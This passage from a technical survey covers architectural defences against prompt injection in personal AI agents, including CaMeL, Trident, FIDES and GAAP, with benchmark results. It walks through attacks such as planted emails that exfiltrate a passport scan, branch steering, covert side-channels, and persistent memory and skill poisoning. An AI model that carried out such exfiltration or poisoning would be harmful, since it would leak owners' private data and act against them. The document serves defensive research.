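CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. It closes the gap in the Bob example by recording where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains its workings and shows a short sample program. In the same style, the flight errand might become:

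```
emails = search_inbox("flight confirmation")
trip = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find Friday's flight in [emails]",
    output_schema=Trip)
scan = open_file("passport scan")
number = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Read the passport number in [scan]",
    output_schema=PassportNumber)
check_in(site=trip.site,
         reference=trip.reference,
         passport=number)
send_email(
    recipient=contacts["sister"],
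    subject="Friday's flight",
    body=trip.flight + " departs " + trip.departure)
```

The privileged model writes this program from the owner's request alone. The quarantined model can only fill in `Trip`, a form with fields for the check-in site, booking reference, flight number and departure time.

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which accepts a restricted version of Python. As each line runs, the interpreter labels the resulting value with its source and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their sources. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are attached to data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which grant access to a resource. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the arguments' labels against a policy. The policy might allow any inbox search but allow an email to be sent only if its recipient comes from a trusted source.

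When the program runs, the inbox search returns the planted email along with the real confirmation. The planted request for the passport scan reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows it, the model has no tools and its answer must fit the form. The program has one line that sends an email, which takes its recipient from the owner's address book and doesn't attach the scan. The attacker can still get false values into the form, and what happens then depends on the value:

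| Value | Origin | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of the email | Address book | Nothing |
| Check-in site | An email | Name a site, but the policy blocks the call or refers it to the owner |
| Booking reference | An email | Make the check-in fail |
| Departure time | An email | Send the sister a false time |

The second row assumes that the policy lets the passport number go only to a site whose address came from a trusted source. In the Bob example, the same kind of rule would catch the attacker's address, because its label would show that it came from the meeting notes. But the label records only where a value came from, so a regional partner's genuine check-in site, which would also come from an email, would carry the same label and need the owner's approval.

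If the interpreter, the labels and the policy are correct, CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't add a tool call to the program or get past the policy. This guarantee doesn't depend on either model resisting the attack. The quarantined model's job is also simple enough for a smaller model running on the owner's computer. With that setup, the company that runs the privileged model would never see the emails.

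### What the fixed program leaves open

The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved." Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and owners who get too many approval requests may stop reading them. Willison otherwise welcomed the design, but he has struggled with access rules in two decades of security work and was nervous about asking ordinary users to think about them.

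Attacks that change data without changing the steps are harder to deal with. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of agents that plan first and then execute, counts an injection as successful if it causes a call outside the agent's plan or corrupts a value the plan uses. The false departure time is therefore a successful injection, even though the agent takes only planned steps. However, the study defines an agent as secure if injections reveal nothing to an attacker beyond what the plan would have revealed anyway. The message to the sister reveals nothing to the attacker, so an agent could send it and still meet this definition.

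False data can also affect which authorised steps the agent takes. Suppose the owner adds, "If the flight is cancelled, cancel the hotel too." The program then contains a branch that cancels the hotel, and an email falsely saying the flight is cancelled can trigger it. *Trident* (2026), which presents a successor to CaMeL, calls this branch steering. A policy that checks only where messages and payments go would not stop it.

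### How many tasks CaMeL can finish

In 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Losing seven percentage points would be a small sacrifice for a guarantee, but *Trident* reports a much larger loss when running CaMeL's public code on the same benchmark. CaMeL completed 42.3% of tasks with GPT-4.1, compared with 82.5% undefended, and 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 86.6% undefended. No attack succeeded against CaMeL with either model.

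Different models may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. *Trident*'s tests also ended a run as soon as the policy denied a call, whereas a product could ask the owner for approval and continue. The lower figures are therefore a pessimistic estimate of how a product would perform with an attentive owner, though each additional completed task would require an approval.

AgentDojo may overstate how well fixed plans work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 AgentDojo tasks that require a change of plan, so a design that failed all of them could still score 94%. *Trident* cites a count of 20 tasks for the broader category in which something the agent reads should affect what it does next. A design that failed all 20 could still score 79%.

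All 60 tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark, AgentDyn, require replanning. They cover shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life, and average about seven steps, roughly twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, but 37.8% of attacks on it succeeded.

CaMeL's score of zero follows almost directly from the choice of tasks, and Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation. The score therefore doesn't predict how often CaMeL would fail a real owner, which depends on how many of that owner's tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts reading. Nobody has published that figure for a personal agent.

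### The case for replanning

Xiang and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, use AgentDojo's figure of 6 in 97 to argue that fixed-plan designs work less well than they appear to. A fixed plan can fail even when nobody is attacking. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has moved its data to a new web address. A useful agent would look up the new address and use it, but an agent with a fixed plan calls the old one repeatedly and never finishes. Debugging software is even harder to plan, because each repair changes what the next test shows.

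The privileged model could write alternatives into the program, such as "if check-in fails, try the partner airline". Xiang and colleagues accept that this helps with a few failures the model can foresee. But it can't foresee them all, and each branch that depends on outside information gives an attacker another choice to influence.

They also think benchmarks overstate how secure these designs are. In most test cases, the attacker tries to make the agent call a tool unrelated to the user's task, which a fixed plan is very good at preventing. Few test cases have the attacker change the amount of a payment the user requested, and a fixed plan may not prevent that.

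Their own design has four main components:

1. The orchestrator, usually a language model, turns the owner's request into a plan and a policy.
2. The approver, usually another model, checks both and can refer unclear points to the owner.
3. The executor turns the next step of the plan into a tool call.
4. The enforcer allows or blocks that call under the policy, using ordinary code, a model or the owner.

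The executor receives the tool's response, or the reason a call was blocked, and reports it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator can then revise the plan and policy, and the approver checks the revision. Suppose the airline's check-in service returns an error saying that a partner operates Friday's flight. CaMeL's program would stop there. In this design, the orchestrator could propose adding the partner's site, and the approver would decide whether to allow it.

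Xiang and colleagues argue that agents in changing environments often need to revise both the plan and the policy. They also argue that some security decisions need a learned model, but only inside a system that tightly limits the model's inputs and the decisions it can make. Code can enforce "never write outside this folder", but it can't easily determine whether a new web address is relevant to the owner's request. Finally, they argue that some questions should go to the owner because no model could answer them. If the owner asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, even a perfect model can't determine whether that means emails with a deadline today or emails with a certain label.

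### Whether a confined judge solves the problem

The second position needs the most defending, because it relies on a model to protect a model. Xiang and colleagues suggest two ways to confine it. In one, the agent's model repeats each instruction it intends to follow, and ordinary code searches for that wording in the owner's request and in the untrusted content. If the instruction came from an email, the system can reject it, ask the owner, or send a structured summary of the proposed change to a judging model that never sees the email.

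In the other, a model uses its judgment to write a small checking program for a single step, and the program then runs as ordinary code. If the task is to find a company's fourth-quarter revenue on a web page, the program might accept only a number from the correct cell of the correct table and ignore every paragraph of text.

Confinement leaves the attacker much less room to persuade the judge, but it also hides the evidence the judge needs to tell the partner's real site from the attacker's. Another component has to read the email and write the summary, and if that component is a model, planted text can mislead it. A search for matching text might also miss an instruction that the agent's model paraphrases.

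*PlanGuard* (2026) has a similar weak point. Its planner sees only the user's instruction and the list of tools, and writes a reference set of actions. The agent can read anything. Code compares each action the agent attempts with the reference set, and a model then judges whether the action is consistent with the user's intent. Untrusted text doesn't affect the reference set, but an attacker can design the action that the model judges.

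So confinement narrows the problem but doesn't remove it. This still helps, because developers can test a narrow judgment about a short structured input much more thoroughly than a model's response to every possible email. Xiang and colleagues concede that a system with a model judge can't offer a complete formal guarantee. They compare it to a human assistant, who may fall for a careful phishing email but won't obey a random post on social media, and they aim to make simple attacks fail and successful ones require much more effort. Their position paper includes no measurements, so the evidence has to come from systems that other researchers have built.

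### Systems that replan

*DRIFT*, an earlier compromise, starts with a plan and lets a model decide whether to depart from it. With the three commercial models in Li and colleagues' main comparison, it completed 30% to 37% of AgentDyn tasks, and 0.8% to 3.1% of attacks succeeded. It therefore recovered a good part of the task completion that CaMeL lost. However, Li and colleagues used fixed attacks, and Xiang and colleagues expect that adaptive attackers could mislead the model that makes this decision.

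*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight check-in to explain a system called GAAP. GAAP lets the agent write new code after seeing some results, and the labels on those results carry over to the new code. The paper reports that GAAP blocked every data-disclosure attack tested and lowered task success by at most 10%. However, GAAP protects only confidentiality, not integrity.

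**Reporting failures from a fixed list.** *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) deals with teams of agents in which a central planner assigns the work. When a subtask fails, the agent responsible must choose from a fixed list of conditions, such as "access denied" or "information not found", rather than describe the problem in its own words. The planner receives only the matching template. It can then use only seven repair operations, including rerunning the subtask, giving it to another agent and inserting a new step. Code checks the repaired plan against the same policies as the original.

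In the flight errand, an agent that a hostile email has taken over could falsely report that the airline's site had refused access. It couldn't suggest which site to try instead. On a benchmark of 14 tasks built around obstacles that no initial plan could anticipate, Kaer did better than ControlValve, which Mallick and colleagues regard as the best existing defence, and Magentic-One, which has no defence:

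| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% |
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% |

Without an attack, Kaer completed 64.3% and 65.7% of tasks, compared with 54.3% and 34.3% for ControlValve. Most attacks that still got through used the output of subtasks that the agent had reported as successful, which Kaer doesn't check by default. Adding a model to check those outputs raised the share of blocked attacks to 96.8% with both GPT-5.6 models, but made the defense rely on a model's judgment again.

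**Limiting what the planner learns.** Trident uses three models: a planner that never reads untrusted text, a reader that reads it but has no tools, and a third model that writes the policy from the owner's request, the tool descriptions and a root policy that an administrator wrote in advance. The planner can question the reader during the task and change its plan based on the answers. Free text, such as a booking reference or a drafted message, comes back sealed, so the planner can use it in a tool call without seeing it. The planner sees an answer only if it comes from a fixed set of options, and ordinary code counts each such answer towards a limit measured in bits.

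A yes-or-no answer costs one bit. Choosing one of *n* candidates, or none of them, costs

log₂(*n* + 1)

In the flight errand, the planner might ask which of twelve known airlines sent the confirmation, at a cost of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits, and whether a partner operates the flight, at a cost of one bit. An attacker who wrote every word in the inbox could then choose among only 13 × 2 = 26 combinations of answers. A second budget covers what the planner learns from whether its queries and tool calls succeed. If the two budgets are *β* and *σ*, untrusted content can lead the agent into at most

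2^(*β* + *σ*)

different sequences of visible behaviour, assuming that the owner's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same. Trident's researchers proved this bound, and also that every call the agent makes must satisfy the root policy. They checked both proofs by computer.

The bound is loose in practice. In *Trident*'s tests, the typical run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 of the second. Even 24 bits in total would allow nearly 17 million sequences, and one wrong bit can do damage if it selects a harmful action that the policy permits. The budgets in the main tests were also too large to stop any run. *Trident* therefore credits its results to the sealed text, the policy and the owner's review.

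The policy can adapt without any model rewriting it. It may contain a rule with a blank, such as "submit the passport number to the check-in site of airline X". Code fills in the blank from a trusted directory once the planner has identified the airline. If the directory lists the regional partner, the errand can continue at the partner's real site, even if an email gives a different address. If it doesn't, the call goes to the owner, as long as the root policy permits it.

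*Trident*'s researchers tested it on ReplanInject, a benchmark they built with 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to content the agent has to read. These are the results with GPT-4.1, where the last column assumes an owner who approves everything:

| System | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
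| No defence | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

In nearly half of CaMeL's ReplanInject runs, the policy denied a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. Progent, whose policy-writing model reads tool results, completed 35.4% of the attacked tasks. Across four models, 5.8% to 11.9% of attacks on Progent succeeded without the owner seeing a request that named the attacker's target, which supports the criticism that attackers can exploit its policy updates. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Trident completed 64.4% of attacked tasks, while FIDES, a system that labels data by source, completed 75.2% when it could ask for approval, though it asked more often than Trident.

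The researchers deliberately chose older models because newer ones resist the standard attacks so well that a defence would have little left to stop. The comparison therefore shows what each architecture adds to a weak model, and the security gain with a current model would probably be smaller. Trident also costs $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject run, compared with at most about $0.05 for an undefended agent.

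On ReplanInject, no attack succeeded against Trident if the owner rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. This included attacks designed specifically against Trident, the best of which succeeded 10% of the time when the owner approved everything. But if owners were no more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, most of the attacks that reached them would succeed. Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and fewer than one request in ten showed the attacker's call, so owners could get used to approving harmless requests.

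Trident is less useful and less secure when the owner's request leaves the choice of actions to the email. It finished every run of the two tasks in which the request named every action. In the 18 tasks where the request set the topic but the actions depended on the content, it completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs. The worst case is a request such as "do what Jane's email says". When the owner approved everything, 14% to 28% of attacks on such tasks succeeded, because the attacker's instruction looked like the ones the owner had asked the agent to follow.

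## Tracking private data through the agent's work

When an owner tells the agent to do what Jane's email says, Jane chooses the actions. The harness can still control where the owner's data goes if it knows which data each action would disclose. Permission to open the passport scan doesn't limit where its contents go, because once the model has read the scan, it can copy the passport number into a web form, a file or an email. In information-flow control, code labels data by source or sensitivity, carries the labels along as the agent works, and blocks any flow that breaks the rules for those labels.

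### Labels and how they combine

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the theory of information-flow control in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies it to AI agents by attaching two kinds of label to data. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether the data is trusted.

Labels are ordered by how restrictive they are. Removing readers from a label makes it more restrictive, so {owner, airline} ranks above {owner, airline, sister}. Similarly, "untrusted" ranks above "trusted". Data can move freely to a more restrictive label but needs special authority to move to a less restrictive one. Some labels, such as {owner, airline} and {owner, sister}, can't be ranked against each other, but any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.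 For lists of readers, the join contains only the readers on both lists. The join of "trusted" and "untrusted" is "untrusted".

A result inherits the join of its inputs' labels. Before the agent sends anything, code checks that every recipient is on the resulting list. If a message draws on inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and goes to a set of recipients *R*, the code allows it only when

*R* ⊆ readers(*x*₁) ∩ readers(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ)

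In the flight errand, suppose the owner and the airline may read the passport number, while the owner, the airline and the sister may read the flight times. The rule then gives these results:

| Proposed disclosure | Who may read the combined data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Passport number to the airline | Owner, airline | Allow |
| Flight times to the sister | Owner, airline, sister | Allow |
| Flight times and passport number to the sister | Owner, airline | Block |
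| Passport number to the attacker | Owner, airline | Block |

The label depends on where the data came from, so it stays in place even if planted text leads the model to translate or disguise the passport number. A filter that searches outgoing emails for passport numbers could miss a disguised one.

Someone still has to assign the labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients. Only the owner and the airline may then read the confirmation, so the rule would block the message to the sister even though the owner asked for it. The system therefore needs two kinds of exception. Declassification releases private data to new readers, and endorsement lets the agent treat chosen untrusted data as trusted. Attackers will try to trigger both, so Costa and colleagues use a policy that allows a message if every recipient is already allowed to read its contents,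 or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. This lets the agent send the sister the flight times at the owner's request, while still preventing a planted instruction from releasing the passport number to the attacker.

The rule can also catch leaks that involve no attack. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes is labeled {Alex}, the join of {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco}, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. It would need approval even to thank him for writing.

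### Why labels spread

Code can't tell the harmless thank-you note from a leak because it can't trace which inputs the model used to write it. An ordinary program computes each value from known inputs, so each value can have its own label. A language model processes the request, the emails and the passport scan together, so any word it writes may depend on any of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls tracking labels through a model an open problem. For now, a cautious system has to treat every output as depending on everything the model has read.

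If the flight assistant reads the passport scan to fill in the check-in form, everything it writes afterwards carries the passport's label. It then needs the owner's approval to send the sister a note that reads "The flight leaves at 14:05". Researchers call this label creep. Joins can only make labels more restrictive, so in a long session nearly every action may eventually need approval.

One remedy is to divide the work among several agents, so that the one writing to the sister never sees the passport. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on more than 9,000 abstract tasks of up to 20 tool calls. The baseline was an ideal layout in which agents communicate directly whenever one needs another's results. Routing messages through a central coordinator spread labels further, because the coordinator picked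 up the label of everything it relayed. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, this raised the share of calls carrying a sensitive label by about five percentage points. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread, as did using more agents, though more agents also meant more connections to monitor. Labels still spread even in the ideal layout. The simulation used no language model and counted only labelled calls, so it doesn't show how many of an owner's tasks would fail.

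More precise tracking also helps, but it weakens the guarantee. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each tool call and drops the labels of the others. With a small open model as the agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for an agent's memory. Using a single label for a whole session never misses a flow but makes the agent impractical to use. Labeling each item separately keeps the agent usable, but an attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between sources, so an item may get too permissive a label.

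*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the tracking and the final check in ordinary code and uses a model only to judge whether a proposed output reveals protected records. This model sees the records and the output but not the conversation, so an attacker can't prompt it directly. The model could approve the note about the 14:05 departure, but it might also approve a message containing a well-disguised passport number.

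### How FIDES keeps labels from spreading

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps restrictive data out of the planning model's input unless the model needs it:

1. A tool returns a result, and code compares its label with the label of everything the planning model has read so far.
2. If the result would make that label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
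3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or open it and accept its label for the rest of the run.
4. Before each tool call, code checks the labels against the policy.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model open a variable and change course, at the cost of restricting what the agent can do next.

A label in FIDES can also record how much information a value can hold. A policy can then allow the agent to act on a yes-or-no answer but not on an email's full text. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed them.

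Those tests used GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed with no attack, and its middle column shows how much label spread can cost:

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Labels and policy, nothing hidden | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

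FIDES recovered part of the loss in every setting except travel. The policy let many travel tools run on untrusted data, so there was little loss to recover, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Averaged over all four settings, its lead over the version that hid nothing grew from 8% with GPT-4o to 16% with o1.

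Attacks succeeded 152 times against the undefended agent. Hiding data without enforcing a policy cut this to 21, and adding the policy cut it to zero. The benchmark's scoring recorded three successes against the full system, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and rejected them. They don't count attacks that alter text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything, so the false departure time wouldn't have counted. The tests also used a fixed attack, and FIDES chose what to hide by whether data was trusted, not whether it was private, so the results show little about how well hiding data limits the spread of confidentiality labels.

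*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended FIDES into a system called Prudentia, which gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can avoid violations. The model can also ask the owner to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the owner can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. Prudentia reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9. But one careless endorsement could also authorise any planted instruction in the email. The paper left out an equivalent for releasing private data because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

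FIDES has been available since May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the software treats data from any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer connects a mailbox without labelling it, the policy will treat all the email in it as safe to act on and to publish, including messages from strangers and the owner's private correspondence.

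### GAAP: deciding which data may go to whom

Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) for personal agents. FIDES and Prudentia rely on labels that separate trusted from untrusted data, and they track those labels through a single task. GAAP instead treats all data and every model as potentially hostile, and it keeps records from one task to the next.

The private data store holds items such as "passport number" and "date of birth". The model receives these names and writes plans that refer to them, while ordinary code looks up the values. An item's name is also its label. An optional search tool can look through the owner's files and suggest a value, but the owner must confirm anything before it enters the store.

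**Tool annotations** are short descriptions of what each tool does with data. They identify who receives the data, which for an email tool includes the recipient's address as well as the email service. They also list which inputs can appear in the tool's output. For example, a food-ordering service may return the list of dishes but never the password. If a tool has no annotation, GAAP treats its output as if it could contain everything the tool has received.

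**The permission database** records the owner's decisions to allow or deny sharing a specific item with a specific recipient. If no entry covers a disclosure, GAAP pauses and prompts the owner for a decision. That decision also applies to later tasks, unless the owner allows the disclosure "just once". The owner can revoke a permission at any time. Annotations make the prompts much clearer because they can refer to sending one named file to one address, when they might otherwise refer to sharing all the owner's files with everyone the email service can reach.

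**The disclosure log** records every private item that GAAP has let out, along with the recipient, the time and the tool call.

The model writes its plan in a small programming language that has only tool calls and "if" statements, so code can easily trace which data reaches which call. In the flight errand, the plan would refer to the passport number by name, and code would insert the value when calling the check-in service, so the model would never need to see the number.

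The agent can also plan in several rounds. A plan can send chosen results back to the model to get a new plan, but GAAP first checks that the owner allows the company running the model to receive that data. Every call in the new plan carries the labels of the data the model received, and these labels accumulate with each round.

Labels can therefore still spread in GAAP, though only from results that a plan passes back to the model. Suppose the airline's service replies that a partner operates Friday's flight, and the plan passes the reply to the model. The airline already has the passport number, so the reply carries the passport number's label unless an annotation rules this out. Every later call then carries that label too, and GAAP will ask whether the sister may have the passport number before sending her the departure time.

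### When the airline sends the passport number back

Private data can also leak through someone who received it legitimately. Suppose the owner checks in on Thursday, and on Friday asks the agent to get the confirmation from the airline's service and email it to the sister. GAAP handles this as follows:

1. On Thursday, the owner allows the airline to receive the passport number. GAAP submits it and records the disclosure in the log.
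2. On Friday, the airline's service returns a confirmation document.
3. GAAP looks up what the airline has received before. It labels the document "passport number", along with any other logged items that the service might return and a label for the document itself.
4. The plan calls the email tool, whose annotation identifies the sister as the recipient.
5. The permission database has no entry that lets the sister receive the passport number, so GAAP asks the owner.

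A system that tracked only Friday's task would treat the confirmation as a new document. It might prompt the owner to approve sending the confirmation, but the owner would have to realise that it could contain a passport number. GAAP does not determine whether the number is actually in the document, so it will sometimes prompt the owner unnecessarily.

The log records only disclosures made through GAAP. If the owner typed the passport number into the airline's website, GAAP would still prompt for permission before sending the confirmation to the sister, but the prompt wouldn't include the passport number.

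### How GAAP performed

Stanley and colleagues assembled 20 tasks, including ordering food, sending a business card and filling in a tax form, with 48 tools available. They ran seven attacks on every task, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attacks were in files the agent read, and one was hidden in a list of discount offers. Three were already in the conversation, including an instruction to use the owner's Social Security number wherever the agent needed a phone number.

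GAAP blocked every attack on every task. All seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks against an undefended agent, and five succeeded against Conseca, the Google prototype whose policy writer never reads the mail. A model acting as judge also failed to stop five. The three attacks placed in the conversation put Conseca at a disadvantage, because it assumes that its context is trustworthy, but it also failed against attacks in files. The researchers estimated that the attacks could realistically apply in only 64 of the 140 combinations of attack and task, so the case for GAAP rests more on its design than on its perfect score.

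GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended agent and did 10% worse on AgentDyn. Both results assume an owner who approves every disclosure, so refusals could lower them. On Stanley and colleagues' own suite, which used real permission checks, GAAP failed two more of the 20 tasks than the undefended agent did, but none of its failures happened because labels had spread too far.

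About 4% of all tasks failed because of the way GAAP plans. In one, the plan had a quarantined model find the most recent email about resetting a password. The model picked one from a suspicious sender, and the plan used it without checking it. An agent that had read the results itself might have noticed the sender's address.

GAAP is also slow, averaging 188 seconds per task on the two public benchmarks, compared with 28 for the undefended agent. It raised the total model cost from $28.25 to $80.78. In a separate run of 100 tasks, it asked the owner 1.5 questions per task, compared with 0.2 for Conseca. Without the permission database, it asked 3.8. But 80 of those tasks were variations on the other 20, so saved answers were unusually likely to apply again. An owner with more varied tasks would probably face more questions.

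### What the guarantee assumes and omits

If the tool annotations are correct, GAAP guarantees that private data goes only to recipients the owner has allowed, even if an attacker controls the model. But if an email tool can copy in extra recipients and its annotation covers only the main one, GAAP won't check the others. Stanley and colleagues hope volunteers will write and audit a public library of annotations, as they do for widely used security software.

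Owners must also keep private data out of their requests. "Check me in for Friday's flight" is safe, but adding the passport number gives it to the model without a label. People will do this because it is the natural way to give an assistant information. Stanley and colleagues suggest software that removes private data from requests, but the owner would then have to trust that software.

GAAP depends most on the owner's answers. If the attacker's email leads the agent to propose sending the passport number to an address that resembles the airline's, GAAP will ask the owner, who may approve it, just as most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. GAAP's questions are easier to judge because they name the item and the recipient, but a mistaken answer can apply to every later task. The permission also doesn't specify a purpose, so an airline that may receive the passport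 number for check-in may receive it for anything else.

Because GAAP doesn't protect integrity, it wouldn't stop a planted email from making the agent cancel the flight, provided the cancellation disclosed nothing new. It also wouldn't stop the false departure time from reaching the sister if she was allowed to receive the flight details. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that protects the agent's actions.

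Integrity labels could catch the false departure time if code assigned them by sender. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, although their tests treated email text as untrusted. A harness could label the airline's authenticated confirmation as trusted and the attacker's email as untrusted, then require a trusted departure time in any message to the sister. The quarantined model would have to read the confirmation separately, because a time extracted from both emails together would inherit the "untrusted" label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that authentication proves where a message came from, not that it is correct, but that would be enough here to keep a stranger from posing as the airline.

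### Leaks through choices and timing

An agent can reveal private data without sending it to anyone. In one of the seven attacks on GAAP, the attacker told the agent to make one tool call if the owner had diabetes and a different call if not. Neither call contained medical data, but anyone who could see which one the agent made would learn whether the owner had diabetes.

FIDES enforces a property called explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of tool calls, changing the private data must not change what an outsider can see in the results. The agent's choice of sequence may still depend on private data, so that choice could reveal some of it. A stronger property, non-interference, covers the choice too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after a call that might read private data.

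*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) found that FIDES missed such indirect influence in 23 of 40 scenarios where data affected the agent's actions through its choices. FIDES also wrongly flagged 94 of 140 scenarios in which the data had no effect, another example of label spread. The paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, caught 37 of the 40 and raised one false alarm in the 140.

GAAP does cover the choice of action, because its plans are explicit programs. When an "if" statement tests private data, GAAP labels every call on either branch with that data until the branches rejoin. In the diabetes attack, both calls would carry the diabetes label, so neither could go to an outsider without the owner's permission. If GAAP blocks a call, the error message carries the label too, so a later step can't reveal the refusal by reacting to it.

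Timing is harder to control. Suppose a plan repeats a harmless step a number of times that depends on private data, then sends a permitted message to the sister. The message isn't labeled private because it comes after the branches have rejoined, but an observer could still learn something from the delay before it. GAAP's protection against indirect leaks covers which calls the agent makes, not how long they take. Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and network message size from their guarantee.

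*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, concludes that such leaks can't be eliminated, and lists the length and wording of legitimate messages as further channels. It reduces the leaks by releasing outside requests in batches at fixed intervals, padding messages to standard sizes, and requiring fixed templates for sensitive work. These measures limit how much an attacker can learn from each errand. A channel that leaks one bit per errand would need about 30 errands to reveal a nine-digit passport number, which holds about 30 bits, but only one to reveal whether the owner has diabetes.

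## Protecting the agent's memory and add-ons

An attacker who extracts a passport number one bit at a time has to steer the agent on about 30 errands, but a single injection might steer all of them if it changes what the agent remembers. A personal agent keeps notes about its owner, edits some of its own instructions and installs skills, and the harness feeds much of this back to the model in later sessions. Researchers call an attack on the notes memory poisoning.

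Suppose the hostile email only says that the owner's travel documents now go to a certain "travel desk", and the model saves this as a useful fact. A month later, the owner asks the agent to check in for another flight. The harness supplies the saved note, and the agent emails the passport scan to the travel desk, which is really the attacker. A filter screening mail on the day of the check-in would find nothing, because the hostile email arrived a month earlier.

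Stored notes can also defeat designs that keep untrusted text out of the plan. CaMeL's privileged model never reads an email, but if the harness gives it the agent's notes along with the owner's request, text copied from an email into those notes reaches it anyway. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, points out that single-session designs like CaMeL and FIDES assume nobody has tampered with the agent's memory.

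### Poisoning a live OpenClaw agent

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with working connections to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe, which ran in test mode. The paper divides an agent's lasting state into three parts:

- **Capability** is what the agent can do. It consists of skills, which contain written instructions and sometimes scripts.
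- **Identity** is how the agent behaves and whom it serves. It includes the agent's persona, its operating rules and the owner's profile.
- **Knowledge** is what the agent has learned, such as facts and the owner's preferences.

The researchers tried to cause 12 harmful outcomes, including emailing a passport scan to an outsider, refunding customers and permanently deleting email. They poisoned one part of the agent's state, then sent a request that could trigger the harm, usually in a new session. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

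Without poisoning, the harmful requests succeeded 24.6% of the time, averaged over four models. Poisoning raised the average to 74.4% for knowledge, 68.3% for capability and 64.3% for identity. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but its rate still rose from 10.0% to between 33.1% and 55.4%. All four models now have successors, which may be more resistant. The prompts also arrived over Telegram, which OpenClaw uses to talk to its owner, so the agent probably accepted false memories more readily than it would have from an email.

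Better models won't necessarily protect against malicious scripts. Opus 4.6 followed malicious text in a skill's instructions only 3.3% of the time, but it ran malicious scripts every time, because the harness can run a script the model has never read.

Wang and colleagues then tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest success rates after poisoning:

| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge poisoned | Identity poisoned | Capability poisoned |
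|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts added to memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety principles added to the rules | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Security skill with a checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

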